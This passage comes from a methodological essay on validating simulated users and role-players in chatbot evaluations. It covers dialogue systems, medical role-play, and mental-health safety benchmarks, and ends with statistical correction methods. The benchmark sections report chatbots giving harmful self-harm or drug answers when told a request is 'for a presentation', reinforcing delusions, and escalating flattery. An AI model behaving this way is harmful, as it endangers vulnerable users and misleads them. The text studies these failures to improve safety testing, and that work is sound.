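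| System | Success with assigned trips (%) | Success with real callers (%) | Words misheard, assigned trips (%) | Words misheard, real callers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| 3 | 89.4 | 64.6 | 27.9 | 42.5 |
| 4 | 74.6 | 71.9 | 27.5 | 35.7 |

The two tests agree closely for systems 1 and 4, with differences of 4.6 and 2.7 points that are no larger than chance could produce with so few test calls (91 and 83). System 3 fell by almost 25 points. It scored 14.8 points higher than system 4 with assigned trips but 7.3 points lower with real callers. Each of those gaps is about two and a half times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), so the change in order is unlikely to be due to chance.

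Black and colleagues attribute much of the fall to speech recognition. System 4 always asked for one piece of information at a time, which probably led real callers to give answers it could recognise. System 3 gave callers less direction. The researchers who made the test calls may have known how to talk to such a system however it phrased its questions, so the test didn't reveal that the public would need more guidance. The researchers differed from real callers in two ways, because they had expertise and didn't need a bus, and the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

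Real goals also make success harder to define. The analysis counted a call as a failure if the system gave neither a time nor a valid reason for not having one. But a real caller might have hung up because the bus had arrived, which never happens to someone with an assigned trip. A customer who leaves the kettle chat early may have given up on her refund, or she may have found the receipt and gone to a branch.

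Recruited participants don't always try harder than real users. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), people edited ten machine-written summaries online to suit an assigned audience, either children or busy managers. Of the 64 who finished, the researchers excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes, too little time to read everything. They excluded another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, which they saw as a sign that those participants weren't taking the task seriously.

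Those exclusions are understandable, but they remove more than half of the participants, and some of the 16 may have found the summary good enough. A person who had to send the summary to her own manager would decide for herself how much to edit it, but when the audience is imaginary, the researcher has to decide how much effort is realistic. Gröner and Chiou report that looser exclusion rules led to similar conclusions, but they had no writers with a real audience for comparison.

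### Actors and real patients

For decades, medical schools have used standardized patients, who are actors or other trained people who role-play the same case for every student so that examiners can compare students fairly. The standardized patient corresponds to the simulated customer, and the student corresponds to the shop's agent. The important question is whether students who do well with standardized patients also do well with real ones.

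Motivational interviewing is a way of talking that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit, such as drinking. Imel, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Therapist Adherence in Motivational Interviewing*, measured how closely 189 therapists followed this method with standardized patients and with real ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.4 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.75. An earlier study of 91 trainees by Decker and colleagues (2013) found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.27, and trainees often reached an adequate standard in one setting but not the other.

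If the shop's agents' scores with role-players correlated this weakly with their scores with real customers, a simulation could match the role-players closely and still be useless for predicting which agents do well with real customers.

Part of the weak agreement comes from differences among real patients rather than from the acting. Imel and colleagues found that therapists' scores depended much more on the patient when the patients were real than when they were standardized. A therapist may get a cooperative patient one day and a hostile one the next, so a few real sessions are a rather noisy measure of skill. Standardized patients make the test fairer by removing that noise, but they also remove much of the variety that therapists deal with at work.

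Vets scored higher for empathy and for treating the client as a partner when the client was an actor than when the client was a real farmer. *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in 'simulated' and 'real-life' consultations differ* (Bard, Forsberg and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of 36 Swedish cattle vets in 106 telephone consultations with actors and 170 consultations with real farmers. Half of the vets had trained in motivational interviewing before the recordings. Coders rated the vets from 1 to 5 on several skills. The average score for empathy was 2.95 with actors and 2.27 with farmers, and the average for treating the client as a partner was 3.12 with actors and 2.05 with farmers.

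Although the vets' scores fell, their order stayed much the same. Bard and colleagues sorted them into four groups by skill and training, and only 5 of the 36 changed groups when the researchers used the real consultations instead of the acted ones. The skill vets showed with actors was also related to what farmers said in the real consultations. Farmers whose vets were in the best group made about 1.5 times as many statements in favour of change as farmers with untrained vets. This result was nearly the same whichever set of consultations the researchers used to form the groups.

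The figure of 5 out of 36 overstates the agreement. The 18 untrained vets were in a separate group in both settings, so all five changes occurred among the 18 trained vets. The researchers also set lower standards for real consultations, because otherwise too few vets would have reached the higher groups. A college that applied the same pass mark in both settings would have found much less agreement.

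It isn't clear why the scores fell. The vets may have shown more empathy with actors because they knew the assessors wanted it. But the conversations also differed, since the actors discussed one problem by telephone, while the farmers met the vet in person and often had several problems at once. The kettle shop would face a milder version of this difference if each of its profiles contained a single request, while a real customer may want to return a kettle, change her address and complain about the last delivery.

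The vets' results suggest that role-players may at least show the shop which of two agents is better, even when both agents score too high. The bus systems show that the shop can't rely on this, especially if one agent needs users who know how to talk to it.

### An old dispute about pretending

Social psychologists argued about a similar substitution in the 1960s and 1970s. Many of their experiments deceived participants, for instance into believing that they were about to receive painful electric shocks. Herbert Kelman objected to this in 1967 and suggested role-play as one alternative, in which participants would know the truth and act as if the situation were real. In the same year, Martin Greenberg used role-play to test a well-known finding that frightened people prefer to wait with others, and obtained broadly similar results.

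In *Role Playing: Psychology by Consensus*, Jonathan Freedman (1969) objected that role-players only guess how they would behave. The guesses may be correct, but researchers can only find out by running the real experiment. A role-play that reproduces one known result doesn't show that the next role-play will be right. Freedman's objection is most serious for surprising results, which people are least likely to guess and researchers most need experiments to discover.

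Some of the evidence supported him. In *Role Playing Versus Deception*, Willis and Willis (1970) compared the two methods. Their role-players reproduced a fairly obvious effect but not a subtler one, in which the influence of one factor depended on another. Arthur Miller reviewed such comparisons in 1972 and concluded that role-play was not an adequate substitute for deception experiments.

Defenders replied that Freedman had lumped together different kinds of role-play. They argued that acting out a scene with other people, without knowing what they will do next, is closer to behaviour than reading a description and predicting what you would do. Don Mixon made this case in *Instead of Deception* (1972), using Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants obeyed orders to give what they believed were shocks of up to 450 volts, although people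 who only heard the procedure described expected almost nobody to do so. Mixon had participants act out the scene and found that their obedience depended on how clearly it implied that the victim was really in danger, and that they stopped obeying when he made the danger unmistakable.

Mixon's distinction counts in favour of the crowdworker with the kettle profile, because she really does talk to the agent. Freedman's objection still applies to whatever she has to imagine, such as how much the refund matters to her. Even if she behaves like real customers on the returns that the shop has already studied, she may not do so on a new kind of request with more money at stake.

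### Predicting your own behaviour

People can misjudge a situation even when they imagine themselves in it. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 young women how they would respond if a male job interviewer asked them three sexually harassing questions, including whether people found them desirable. Most said they would confront him in some way, and 68 per cent said they would refuse to answer at least one question.

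The researchers then advertised a job as a research assistant and interviewed 50 women who believed the job was real. The interviewer asked 25 of them the three questions, and all 25 answered every one. If the true rate of refusal had been anywhere near 68 per cent, this would have been practically impossible, even in such a small group. Women who imagined the interview were much more likely to expect anger than fear, whereas women who went through it reported fear more often than anger.

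These women belonged to the group in question, so their error can't come from an outsider's stereotype of it. They wrongly predicted how the situation would affect them, and wanting the job was part of that situation. Recruiting group members therefore doesn't remove the problem if their goal is still assigned. People with low vision who pretend to return a kettle may read and type exactly as they do at home, but still complain to a rude agent more readily than they would if the agent controlled their money.

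Role-players could also be too patient. The recruited callers in Pittsburgh put up with more from the bus system than real callers did, perhaps because they had agreed to take part and were in no hurry. Real callers could hang up and walk to the stop, but the women in the interview room couldn't leave without giving up the job. Whether role-players are too patient or too defiant probably depends on what real users would lose by staying or by leaving. The shop could test this by comparing role-players with customers returning cheap and expensive items, since a customer may give up on returning a $30 kettle after ten minutes but spend an hour trying to return a $900 television.

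## Which alignment evaluations rest on one stand-in checked against another?

Researchers also use simulated users to test how chatbots treat people who are suicidal, delusional or very young. The ethical reasons for simulating these people also limit how much data researchers have from real patients or teenagers to check the simulations against. So they usually check them against another stand-in, such as a clinician's opinion of whether a simulated teenager sounds real.

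### The links in one safety test

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated 13- to 17-year-olds. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, each with a teenager's situation, an opening message and facts to reveal later. One language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the teenager. Another, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored the chatbot's replies on 22 safety criteria, such as whether it encouraged emotional dependence. The failure rate was 43.3 per cent. It fell to 24.9 per cent when the instructions said the user was a teenager and told the chatbot to put safety first.

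Anyone who wants to apply these figures to real teenagers has to assume four things:

| Assumption | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The scenarios resemble real teenagers' problems | The clinicians' experience, and a second clinician's review of each scenario |
| The simulated teenager writes and reacts as a real one would | Clinicians' realism ratings of 40 conversations |
| The model scores replies as clinicians would | Ten clinicians' scores for 30 conversations |
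| Replies that clinicians call unsafe are the ones that harm teenagers | Clinical guidance and earlier research |

This is a proxy chain, a series of stand-ins that researchers check only against one another. The clinicians know real teenagers from their work, but Mock and colleagues acknowledge that no teenagers validated the simulated replies.

The checks are also weaker than they first appear. The scoring model agreed with the clinicians' majority on 91 per cent of 612 judgements, but most of these were about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. On the 58 judgements about the quality of a reply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Four clinicians rated Terra, a candidate model for playing the teenager, "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but they had no real teenagers' messages to compare it with.

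### Three links of 0.8

Suppose researchers could score the 18 chatbots in four ways:

1. by their conversations with simulated teenagers
2. by their conversations with adults posing as teenagers
3. by their conversations with real teenagers
4. by how well real teenagers fare after using them

Suppose also that each list of scores correlates at 0.8 with the next. If the errors at each link are independent, the correlations multiply, and the simulated scores correlate at 0.51 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) with how teenagers fare. They would explain about 26 per cent (0.51²) of the variation in those outcomes.

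If the errors aren't independent, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.35 to 1. The lower limit is the case where the angles that represent the three correlations (about 37 degrees each) add up to about 111 degrees.

| Number of links | Correlation if every link is 0.8 and errors are independent | Lowest possible correlation if every link is 0.8 | What each link must exceed to guarantee a positive correlation |
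|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.51 | −0.35 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.41 | −0.84 | 0.92 |

The worst case is unlikely because all the errors would have to push the scores in the same direction. But the model and the adult testers probably share some stereotypes of teenagers, so the correlation over the whole chain could easily be below 0.51.

Published checks rarely report the numbers this calculation needs. A realism rating of 4 out of 5 can't replace a correlation between two lists of safety scores, and a scoring model's agreement with clinicians doesn't show whether the simulated teenager behaved like a real one. If even one link is unmeasured, the guarantee no longer holds, however strong the other links are.

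### Clinicians as judges of realism

*VERA-MH* (2026) is a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked an earlier version against six clinicians from Spring Health, which developed the test. The clinicians scored 90 simulated conversations. They agreed with one another at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the scoring model agreed with their majority at 0.81.

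The simulated users did less well. On a five-point scale of realism, they averaged 3.4 for how they came across as people with mental health problems and 2.9 for how they communicated. The clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of suicide risk 72 per cent of the time, but matched the intended openness about it (low, moderate or high) only 36.5 per cent of the time, close to the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. People who barely hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, and these simulated users may not have represented them properly.

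The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reported an earlier, more favourable check, in which clinicians who rated a small set of conversations generally found the simulated users highly realistic. The developers have since changed the simulation to make it less repetitive and increased the number of profiles from 10 to 100, so the less favourable ratings may not apply to the current version either.

Clinicians may also be the wrong people to judge whether a simulated user is realistic. *VERA-MH* points out that they probably know therapy transcripts best, whereas people usually write to chatbots much more directly. A simulated user who talks like a patient in therapy could therefore seem realistic to a clinician but be unlike the people who use chatbots.

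In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated patients more realistic by modelling how their thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. One model turns a patient's profile into a diagram of these effects, which might show that fear makes it hard to concentrate. A second model uses the diagram to play the patient. During training, the first model tries to reconstruct the diagram from the resulting conversation, and the second learns to favour conversations that make the reconstruction more accurate. GPT-5 produced the 3,096 profiles by expanding 516 psychotherapy case reports, so they start from real patients, but the training rewards the second model for expressing what the first can detect.

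Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees then tested the result. Each wrote a profile of a patient with a condition they said they knew how to treat, and spent 15 minutes interviewing each of four simulators playing that patient, without knowing which was which. SimAI had the highest average ratings for authenticity (4.60 out of 5) and resemblance to a real patient (4.47). Because the interviewers had written the profiles themselves, a high rating shows that the simulated patient fitted their idea of such a patient. No real patients took part, and Li and colleagues say the ratings don't establish that the diagrams match what drives real patients' behaviour.

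SimAI scored 3.87 for staying in role, compared with 4.47 for the best alternative. Li and colleagues suggest that its more varied behaviour may have looked inconsistent. If so, a simulator could receive lower realism ratings for reproducing the variety of real patients.

The researchers also used 42 simulated patients to test whether chatbots reinforce delusions in long conversations. Of the three chatbots tested, GPT-4o was the riskiest and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest. Psychologists role-playing vulnerable users had earlier found similar failures. This makes it less likely that a quirk of the simulator caused the failures, but neither set of conversations involved real patients.

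Some checks compare the simulated user only with its instructions, not with real patients. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two of the researchers, both with doctoral training in clinical psychology, rated single messages for distress and delusional content, then compared their ratings with what the simulated user had been instructed to express. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) reports perfect agreement between simulated patients and their profiles on details such as name, age and smoking.

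### Adults posing as teenagers

Adults sometimes pose as teenagers to test a chatbot. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did this for *Fake Friend*, a 2025 report on ChatGPT. These adults are role-playing an assigned identity, and their choice of words can greatly affect the result.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, later gave the centre's prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to several chatbots, with and without the added sentence "This is for a presentation". With that sentence, the share of harmful answers rose from 4.1 to 43.0 per cent for DeepSeek V3 on drugs and from 58 to 83 per cent for GPT-5.1 on eating disorders, but fell from 29 to 23 per cent for GPT-5.2 on self-harm.

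These figures show that the chatbots can give harmful answers to such questions. Estimating how often teenagers receive them would require knowing what teenagers ask and how often they offer an excuse. An adult tester can invent a plausible excuse but can't know how common it is among teenagers.

### Automated behaviour audits

Petri is an open-source tool for automated audits, in which one language model plays a user and tries to make another misbehave. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used it to test nine chatbots. Each simulated user had one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, and one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan. Each of the 30 resulting profiles was run three times with each chatbot, for a total of 810 conversations.

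Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. A scoring model gave the conversations an average of 8.15 out of 10 for realism, and 27 clinicians gave 488 exchanges an average of 4.15 out of 5. Both ratings are favourable, but they come from outsiders, and nobody compared the messages with those of people who have the conditions.

The scores for the chatbots' behaviour have a similar limitation. Two scoring models from different companies correlated with each other at 0.91 on whole conversations. On single replies, the scoring model correlated with a clinician at only 0.49, and two clinicians correlated with each other at 0.41. The clinicians' disagreement explains part of the difference. If that disagreement is independent noise, the model would correlate with the average of very many clinicians at about 0.77 (0.49 ÷ √0.41). That would be fairly good evidence that the scores track harm, unless most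 clinicians share a mistaken belief about what harms people with psychosis.

The results also depend on which model plays the user and scores the replies. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the chatbot being tested, it averaged 1.02 on a 1-to-10 scale of concerning behaviour if Claude models did both jobs, and 1.9 if GPT-5 did. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that Claude's good result isn't due to favouritism, because 1.9 is still lower than the next-best score, GPT-5's 3.02. But the 3.02 comes from the audit run by Claude models. Ruling out favouritism would require GPT-5 to audit the other chatbots too.

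*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep up with users who express themselves badly or change their minds. Each simulated user had one of five decision-making styles, such as avoidant or spontaneous. Independent judges identified the style from the messages much more often than the 20 per cent expected by chance. A caricature would also pass this check, because an exaggerated avoidant user is easier to recognise than most real ones.

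The researchers also examined 16,596 sessions with real users of a deployed agent. Where two judges agreed, 23.7 per cent of the sessions contained a mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted, and every broad type of miscommunication in the test occurred. The sessions are therefore evidence that real users have the kinds of misunderstanding in the test, but not that the simulated users respond as real users would when an agent asks them to clarify.

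### Predicting what offends another group

Annotators can also stand in for other people. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) introduced vicarious offence, in which annotators predict whether content would offend someone from another group. For example, a Democrat might predict how Republicans would react to a political post. A model that reproduces these predictions stands in for Democrats, who are themselves standing in for Republicans.

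This link is fairly easy to test because Republicans can rate the same posts themselves. Without their ratings, a model could score well by making the same mistakes as the Democrats. Those mistakes could well include exaggeration, which Graham, Ahler and their colleagues found in their studies of political stereotypes, although neither study covered offence.

### Simulating people who can answer for themselves

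*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of the chain of stand-ins by comparing simulated users with the people they imitated. In a 2023 study, 1,500 people described themselves, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back to compare four versions of a chatbot: a general-purpose model, one with extra training on all participants' preferences, one with extra training on the individual participant's preferences, and one given a written description of the participant.

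Participants talked to all four versions side by side without knowing which was which, then ranked them. They did this four times, once about anything they liked and once each about their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played each participant, using the person's demographic details and self-described values and preferences.

In the simulation's Sim-Judgement condition, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the Sim-Dynamic condition, it received only the instructions about the topic, held its own conversations and then ranked the chatbots. Kirk and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. They also converted each participant's numerical ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the participant gave directly.

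| Source of the ranking | Kendall's tau with the participant's ranking | Pairs of chatbots in the same order (of 6) | Favourite chatbot identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 3.0 | 25 |
| Sim-Dynamic | 0.11 | 3.3 | 32.3 |
| Sim-Judgement | 0.22 | 3.7 | 40.1 |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 4.7 | 68.8 |

Even with a detailed profile, the simulated users predicted an individual's preferences only a little better than guessing. The last row is a suitable ceiling for Sim-Judgement, because both rankings concern the same conversations. It is too high for Sim-Dynamic, because if participants had repeated the whole experiment, the chatbots would have given different answers and the participants' rankings would probably have changed too.

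Simulated and human preferences were much closer on average. Estimates of how strongly people in general preferred each chatbot correlated with the human estimates at 0.99 for Sim-Judgement and 0.98 for Sim-Dynamic. These correlations are based on only four chatbots, and Sim-Judgement reversed the order of the top two, which were nearly tied in the human estimates.

Some of the simulated users' errors probably cancelled out in the averages. In Sim-Dynamic, GPT-4o ranked the first-listed chatbot best in 44.9 per cent of cases and the last-listed one best in 7.2 per cent. People showed little bias towards the first-listed chatbot (24.1 and 28.6 per cent). Because the order was random, GPT-4o's bias helped and hurt each chatbot about equally often. A developer who always listed the new version of a chatbot first would get a very misleading result.

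The simulated users also discussed a narrower range of topics, especially when the subject was emotional wellbeing. A language model rated flattery and excessive agreement on a ten-point scale, giving the simulated users an average of 3.41 and real participants 1.18.

*PRISM-X* tested the link between simulated users and the people they represent, but the participants were paid and the researchers chose three of the four topics. The study therefore can't show how well GPT-4o imitates someone who turns to a chatbot in a crisis. It also doesn't show what the best simulators can do, because GPT-4o is an old model and the researchers gave it simple instructions.

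### Finding a fault and estimating its rate

Realism matters less when a test is meant only to provoke a failure. If a chatbot encourages a simulated teenager to keep self-harm secret, its developer should fix that fault, even if the simulated teenager writes oddly. *VERA-MH* makes the related point that knowing where a chatbot fails can be more useful than knowing its score.

This defence works as long as the reply really is harmful and some real user might send similar messages. The second condition is easy to meet when a chatbot has very many users. Bentley and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of about 1.2 million people a week whose messages to ChatGPT indicate a suicide plan or intent. A fault that affected only one in 10,000 of them would still affect 120 people a week.

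But a chatbot that never fails with simulated users may still fail with real ones. Kirk and colleagues found that when a real user became more flattering, the chatbot tended to become more flattering in its next reply, whereas it became less flattering when a simulated user did the same. A test with these simulated users could miss a chatbot's tendency to join a user in escalating flattery.

The defence also doesn't cover claims about how often a fault occurs. Mock and colleagues made about nine versions of each scenario and counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any version, so their figure of 43.3 per cent isn't the share of conversations that go wrong. In the conversations where the chatbot offered outside help, the failure rate was 19.9 per cent if the simulated teenager accepted and 23.7 per cent if they declined.

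That difference is small, but for emotional dependence it was 17.6 percentage points. An estimate for real teenagers would therefore depend heavily on how many of them decline help. The researchers varied the teenagers' responses to see what difference they made, not to match how often each occurs. Letting simulated users respond freely might not solve this, since Huang found that they push back in different situations from real users.

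Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor". The term is reasonable for the kinds of fault they found, since other users might reveal more, but it is misleading for frequency. They instructed the simulated user to seek out failures, which most real users don't do, so the true rate could be well below the audit's.

Claims about who is most at risk need realistic simulated users too. In the same audit, chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. The chatbots may treat these groups differently, or Claude may have played mania more extremely than obsessive-compulsive disorder. When the researchers replaced the user's message just before a bad reply with a calmer one, the new reply was less concerning. The results therefore depend partly on how strongly the simulated user expresses the condition.

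Real conversations can show how often a fault occurs, but dangerous situations may be rare among them. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs four of the six researchers. Ash's separate safety filter missed 80 conversations that clinicians confirmed were about suicide or self-harm, but the chatbot itself gave details of crisis services in 77 of them.

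Clinicians also read a random sample of 600 conversations and found none in which Ash failed to give these details when it should have, so it probably fails in fewer than 0.5 per cent of all conversations. But only six of the 600 were about suicide or self-harm. Even if Ash failed in 39 per cent of such conversations, it would get six in a row right about 5 per cent of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). To show with similar confidence that it fails in fewer than one in 100 of them, clinicians would need about 300 without a failure. If 1 per cent of all conversations are about suicide or self-harm, as in this sample, they would have to read about 30,000 to find that many.

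## How can a role-player benchmark be tested and corrected?

The shop can test how well its role-players portray customers with low vision by having both groups run the same errands and comparing the results. If the simulated customer runs those errands too, the shop can also see whether the simulation and the role-players make the same mistakes.

### Three groups and the same errands

The shop has to collect conversations with real customers first, because it can give role-players the same errands but can't give anyone a real need. Suppose it collects 300 conversations between its agent and consenting customers with low vision, ten for each of 30 kinds of errand. It splits the customers at random into two halves, each with five conversations of every kind.

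The shop then writes up the second half's 150 errands as tasks. Sighted role-players carry out each task once, and so does the simulated customer. Both have the same agent and order history that the real customer had. For each group, the shop averages a measure, such as the number of messages sent, over each kind of errand and correlates these 30 averages with those of the first half.

The correlation between the two halves of real customers is the human ceiling. The role-players and the simulation carry out the second half's errands, and the shop compares them with the first half, just as it does the second half. All the groups need equal numbers of conversations. Otherwise, if the halves correlate at 0.80, a simulator that ran every errand hundreds of times could reach about 0.89 (√0.80) simply because its averages would contain less chance variation than those of five customers.

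With a ceiling of 0.80, the results might look like one of these rows:

| Role-players with first half | Simulation with first half | Simulation with role-players | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 | Both portray the members well on this measure |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.85 | The simulation and the role-players share errors |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 | The simulation is better than the role-players |
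| 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.45 | The role-players are a good reference and the simulation is poor |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Both are poor, mostly for different reasons |

In the second row, a check against role-players alone would have approved a bad simulation. In the third row, the model may have learned from text that people with low vision wrote and the role-players have never read. A developer who adjusted that simulation to match the role-players more closely would probably make it worse.

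Real results will be less clear, because correlations based on only 30 kinds of errand are imprecise. If the ceiling is low, the shop needs more customers before it can judge anyone. It should also compare averages and spread, which a correlation doesn't measure.

Splitting the customers also lets the shop test directly for shared error. The shop subtracts the first half's averages from the simulation's, subtracts the second half's from the role-players', and correlates the two lists of differences. A clearly positive correlation means that the simulation and the role-players tend to be wrong in the same direction. The shop uses separate halves because subtracting the same half from both would put that half's chance variation into both lists. If the simulation's errors, the role-players' errors and the chance variation were independent and equally large, the shared chance variation alone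 would produce a correlation of 0.5.

### Genuine patients, feigners and models

*The Average Patient* (2026) comes close to this design. It uses data from university students who rated 20 post-traumatic symptoms from 0 to 4 on a questionnaire. Sixty-nine had been injured. Another 39 were uninjured but had heard that an injury would earn them a tuition discount and that nobody would find out if they lied. A third group of 46 uninjured students answered honestly. Seventeen language models played the same roles.

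The researchers compared people and models with the same total score to see which symptoms they reported, regardless of how ill they seemed overall. The feigners answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as the injured students (95 per cent interval 0.75 to 1.03), while models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often. The models tended to report a little of every symptom, whereas real patients have some symptoms and lack others.

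This resembles the fourth row of the table, in which the role-players are a good reference and the simulation is poor. But the uninjured students who answered honestly matched the injured ones just as well (0.99). The feigners may have done well on this measure because they filled in the questionnaire as people generally do, not because they understood what an injury is like. A classifier also failed to distinguish the feigners from the injured students, but each comparison included only 14 to 24 injured students, so it could easily have missed a difference.

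### Separating identity from goal

If role-players differ from real customers, the shop won't know whether the cause is the role-players' eyesight or their having nothing to return. The shop can separate the two by adding a fourth group, people with low vision who carry out the second half's errands as assigned tasks. Seshadri and colleagues similarly had people use their own dialect for errands they had been given.

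Suppose the agent succeeds with 71 per cent of the role-players, 65 per cent of the members with assigned goals and 58 per cent of the real customers. Of the 13-point gap between role-players and real customers, 6 points come from the difference in identity between the first two groups and 7 from the difference in goal between the last two. This division assumes that identity matters as much with a real goal as with an assigned one. Testing that assumption would need a fifth group, of sighted people with a real return who pretend to have low vision, and customers would probably have little reason to agree to that.

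The fourth group needs many more conversations, because with 150 in each group, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 10.5 points and could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 670 conversations per group, or somewhat fewer if the shop compares the groups errand by errand.

The written tasks can also introduce a bias. A customer who complained because the agent kept failing may be described in the task as a person who complains a lot, and the role-player then complains to a good agent too. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among ten faults that a check of simulated users should detect. To avoid it, the task writer should describe what the customer wanted and knew at the start, and leave out how the conversation went.

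### Planting faults to test the scores

A good score is useful only if a worse simulator would have scored lower. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this by adding their ten faults, one at a time, to simulated users. They had built these users from real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps and games. One faulty version, for instance, pursued a different goal, and another approved broken work.

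Three earlier sets of measures, including one adapted from SimulatorArena, each detected only five or six of the ten faults. None detected a simulated user that favoured one agent over the others, and their combined scores rose when simulated users accepted broken work. The new measures detected all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same researchers chose the faults and designed the measures.

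The researchers then compared six simulators with 351 real sessions, and none was best at everything. The SimulatorArena simulator best matched the reference ranking of the agents, while the researchers' own simulator best matched the users' behavior.

The shop could similarly tell one version of its simulated customer to accept a refusal as if it were a refund. If that version scores as well as the original, the scores can't show whether the simulation handles refusals realistically.

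### Correcting the simulation with a small sample of members

A simulator that fails the comparison can still be useful if the shop measures its error and subtracts it. Suppose simulated customers succeed on 76 per cent of all the shop's 2,000 tasks. On 200 of these, chosen at random, the shop also has results from members, who succeed on 58 per cent. Simulated customers succeed on 74 per cent of the same 200. The simulation is therefore 16 points too high on the shared tasks, and the corrected estimate for all the tasks is

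76 + (58 − 74) = 60 per cent

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference (PPI). *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) explains that survey researchers have used the same calculation for averages since the 1970s. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies the method to studies that combine many simulated participants with fewer human ones.

The uncertainty depends on how often the member and the simulated customer get the same result on the same task. Suppose that both succeed on 104 of the shared tasks, only the member on 12, only the simulated customer on 44, and neither on 40. Subtracting the simulated result from the member's gives +1 on 12 tasks, −1 on 44 and 0 on the rest. These differences have a variance of 0.2544, and the simulated results on the full set have a variance of 0.1824 (0.76 × 0.24). The standard error is

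√(0.1824 ÷ 2,000 + 0.2544 ÷ 200) = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points

The formula treats the shared tasks and the full set as separate samples, but the overlap makes little difference here.

| Method | Estimate (%) | Standard error (points) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers alone | 76.0 | 1.0 | 74.1 to 77.9 |
| Members alone | 58.0 | 3.5 | 51.2 to 64.8 |
| Full correction | 60.0 | 3.7 | 52.8 to 67.2 |
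| Tuned correction | 58.9 | 3.2 | 52.6 to 65.1 |

The simulation alone has the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong number. The full correction gives a less precise estimate than the members alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens when the variance of the predictions is more than about twice their covariance with the real results. Here the variance on the shared tasks is 0.192, slightly more than twice the covariance, which is 0.182.

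The tuned version avoids this by giving the simulation less weight. The full correction can also be written as 58 + (76 − 74), which adjusts the members' result because the shared tasks were 2 points harder than average for the simulation. The tuned version adds only part of those 2 points:

58 + 0.43 × (76 − 74) = 58.9 per cent

The best weight is the covariance between members' and simulated results, divided by the variance of the simulated results times (1 + n/N), where n is the number of shared tasks and N is the number in the full set. Here that is 0.0908 ÷ (0.1924 × 1.1) = 0.43. If the simulated results are unrelated to the members' results, the weight is about 0 and the estimate is roughly the members' own average.

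The gain is modest, equivalent to having results from about 238 members instead of 200. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), a large set of predictions reduces the number of human results needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the predictions and the human results. The correlation of 0.42 in this example saves about 18 per cent. Halving the number of members would require a correlation of 0.71. Gains in actual studies have been similarly small. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions on moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions.

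### What the correction assumes

Song and colleagues list three assumptions. The tasks and people in the shared sample must come from the same population as those in the full set. The predictions must come from a model that hasn't learned from the shared sample. And every case must include the information the model needs to make its prediction, such as a complete profile.

The first is the most doubtful for the shop. Members who volunteer may be more comfortable with chatbots than those who don't, which would make the correction too small. If the shop knows how volunteers differ, for example in age, it can reweight them. If they differ in ways it hasn't recorded, both the corrected estimate and the estimate from the members alone are biased.

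A developer breaks the second assumption by improving the simulator until it matches the members' 200 conversations and then measuring its error on those same conversations. The measured error will be smaller than the simulator's error on other tasks. The developer can avoid this by using half of the conversations to improve the simulator and the other half to measure its error. Song and colleagues warn that data alone can't usually show whether the first two assumptions hold, so the shop has to design the study to make sure they do.

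The standard error above also treats the 200 results as independent. If 40 members each did five tasks, and results from the same member correlated at 0.2, the standard error of the full correction would rise from 3.7 to about 4.9 points.

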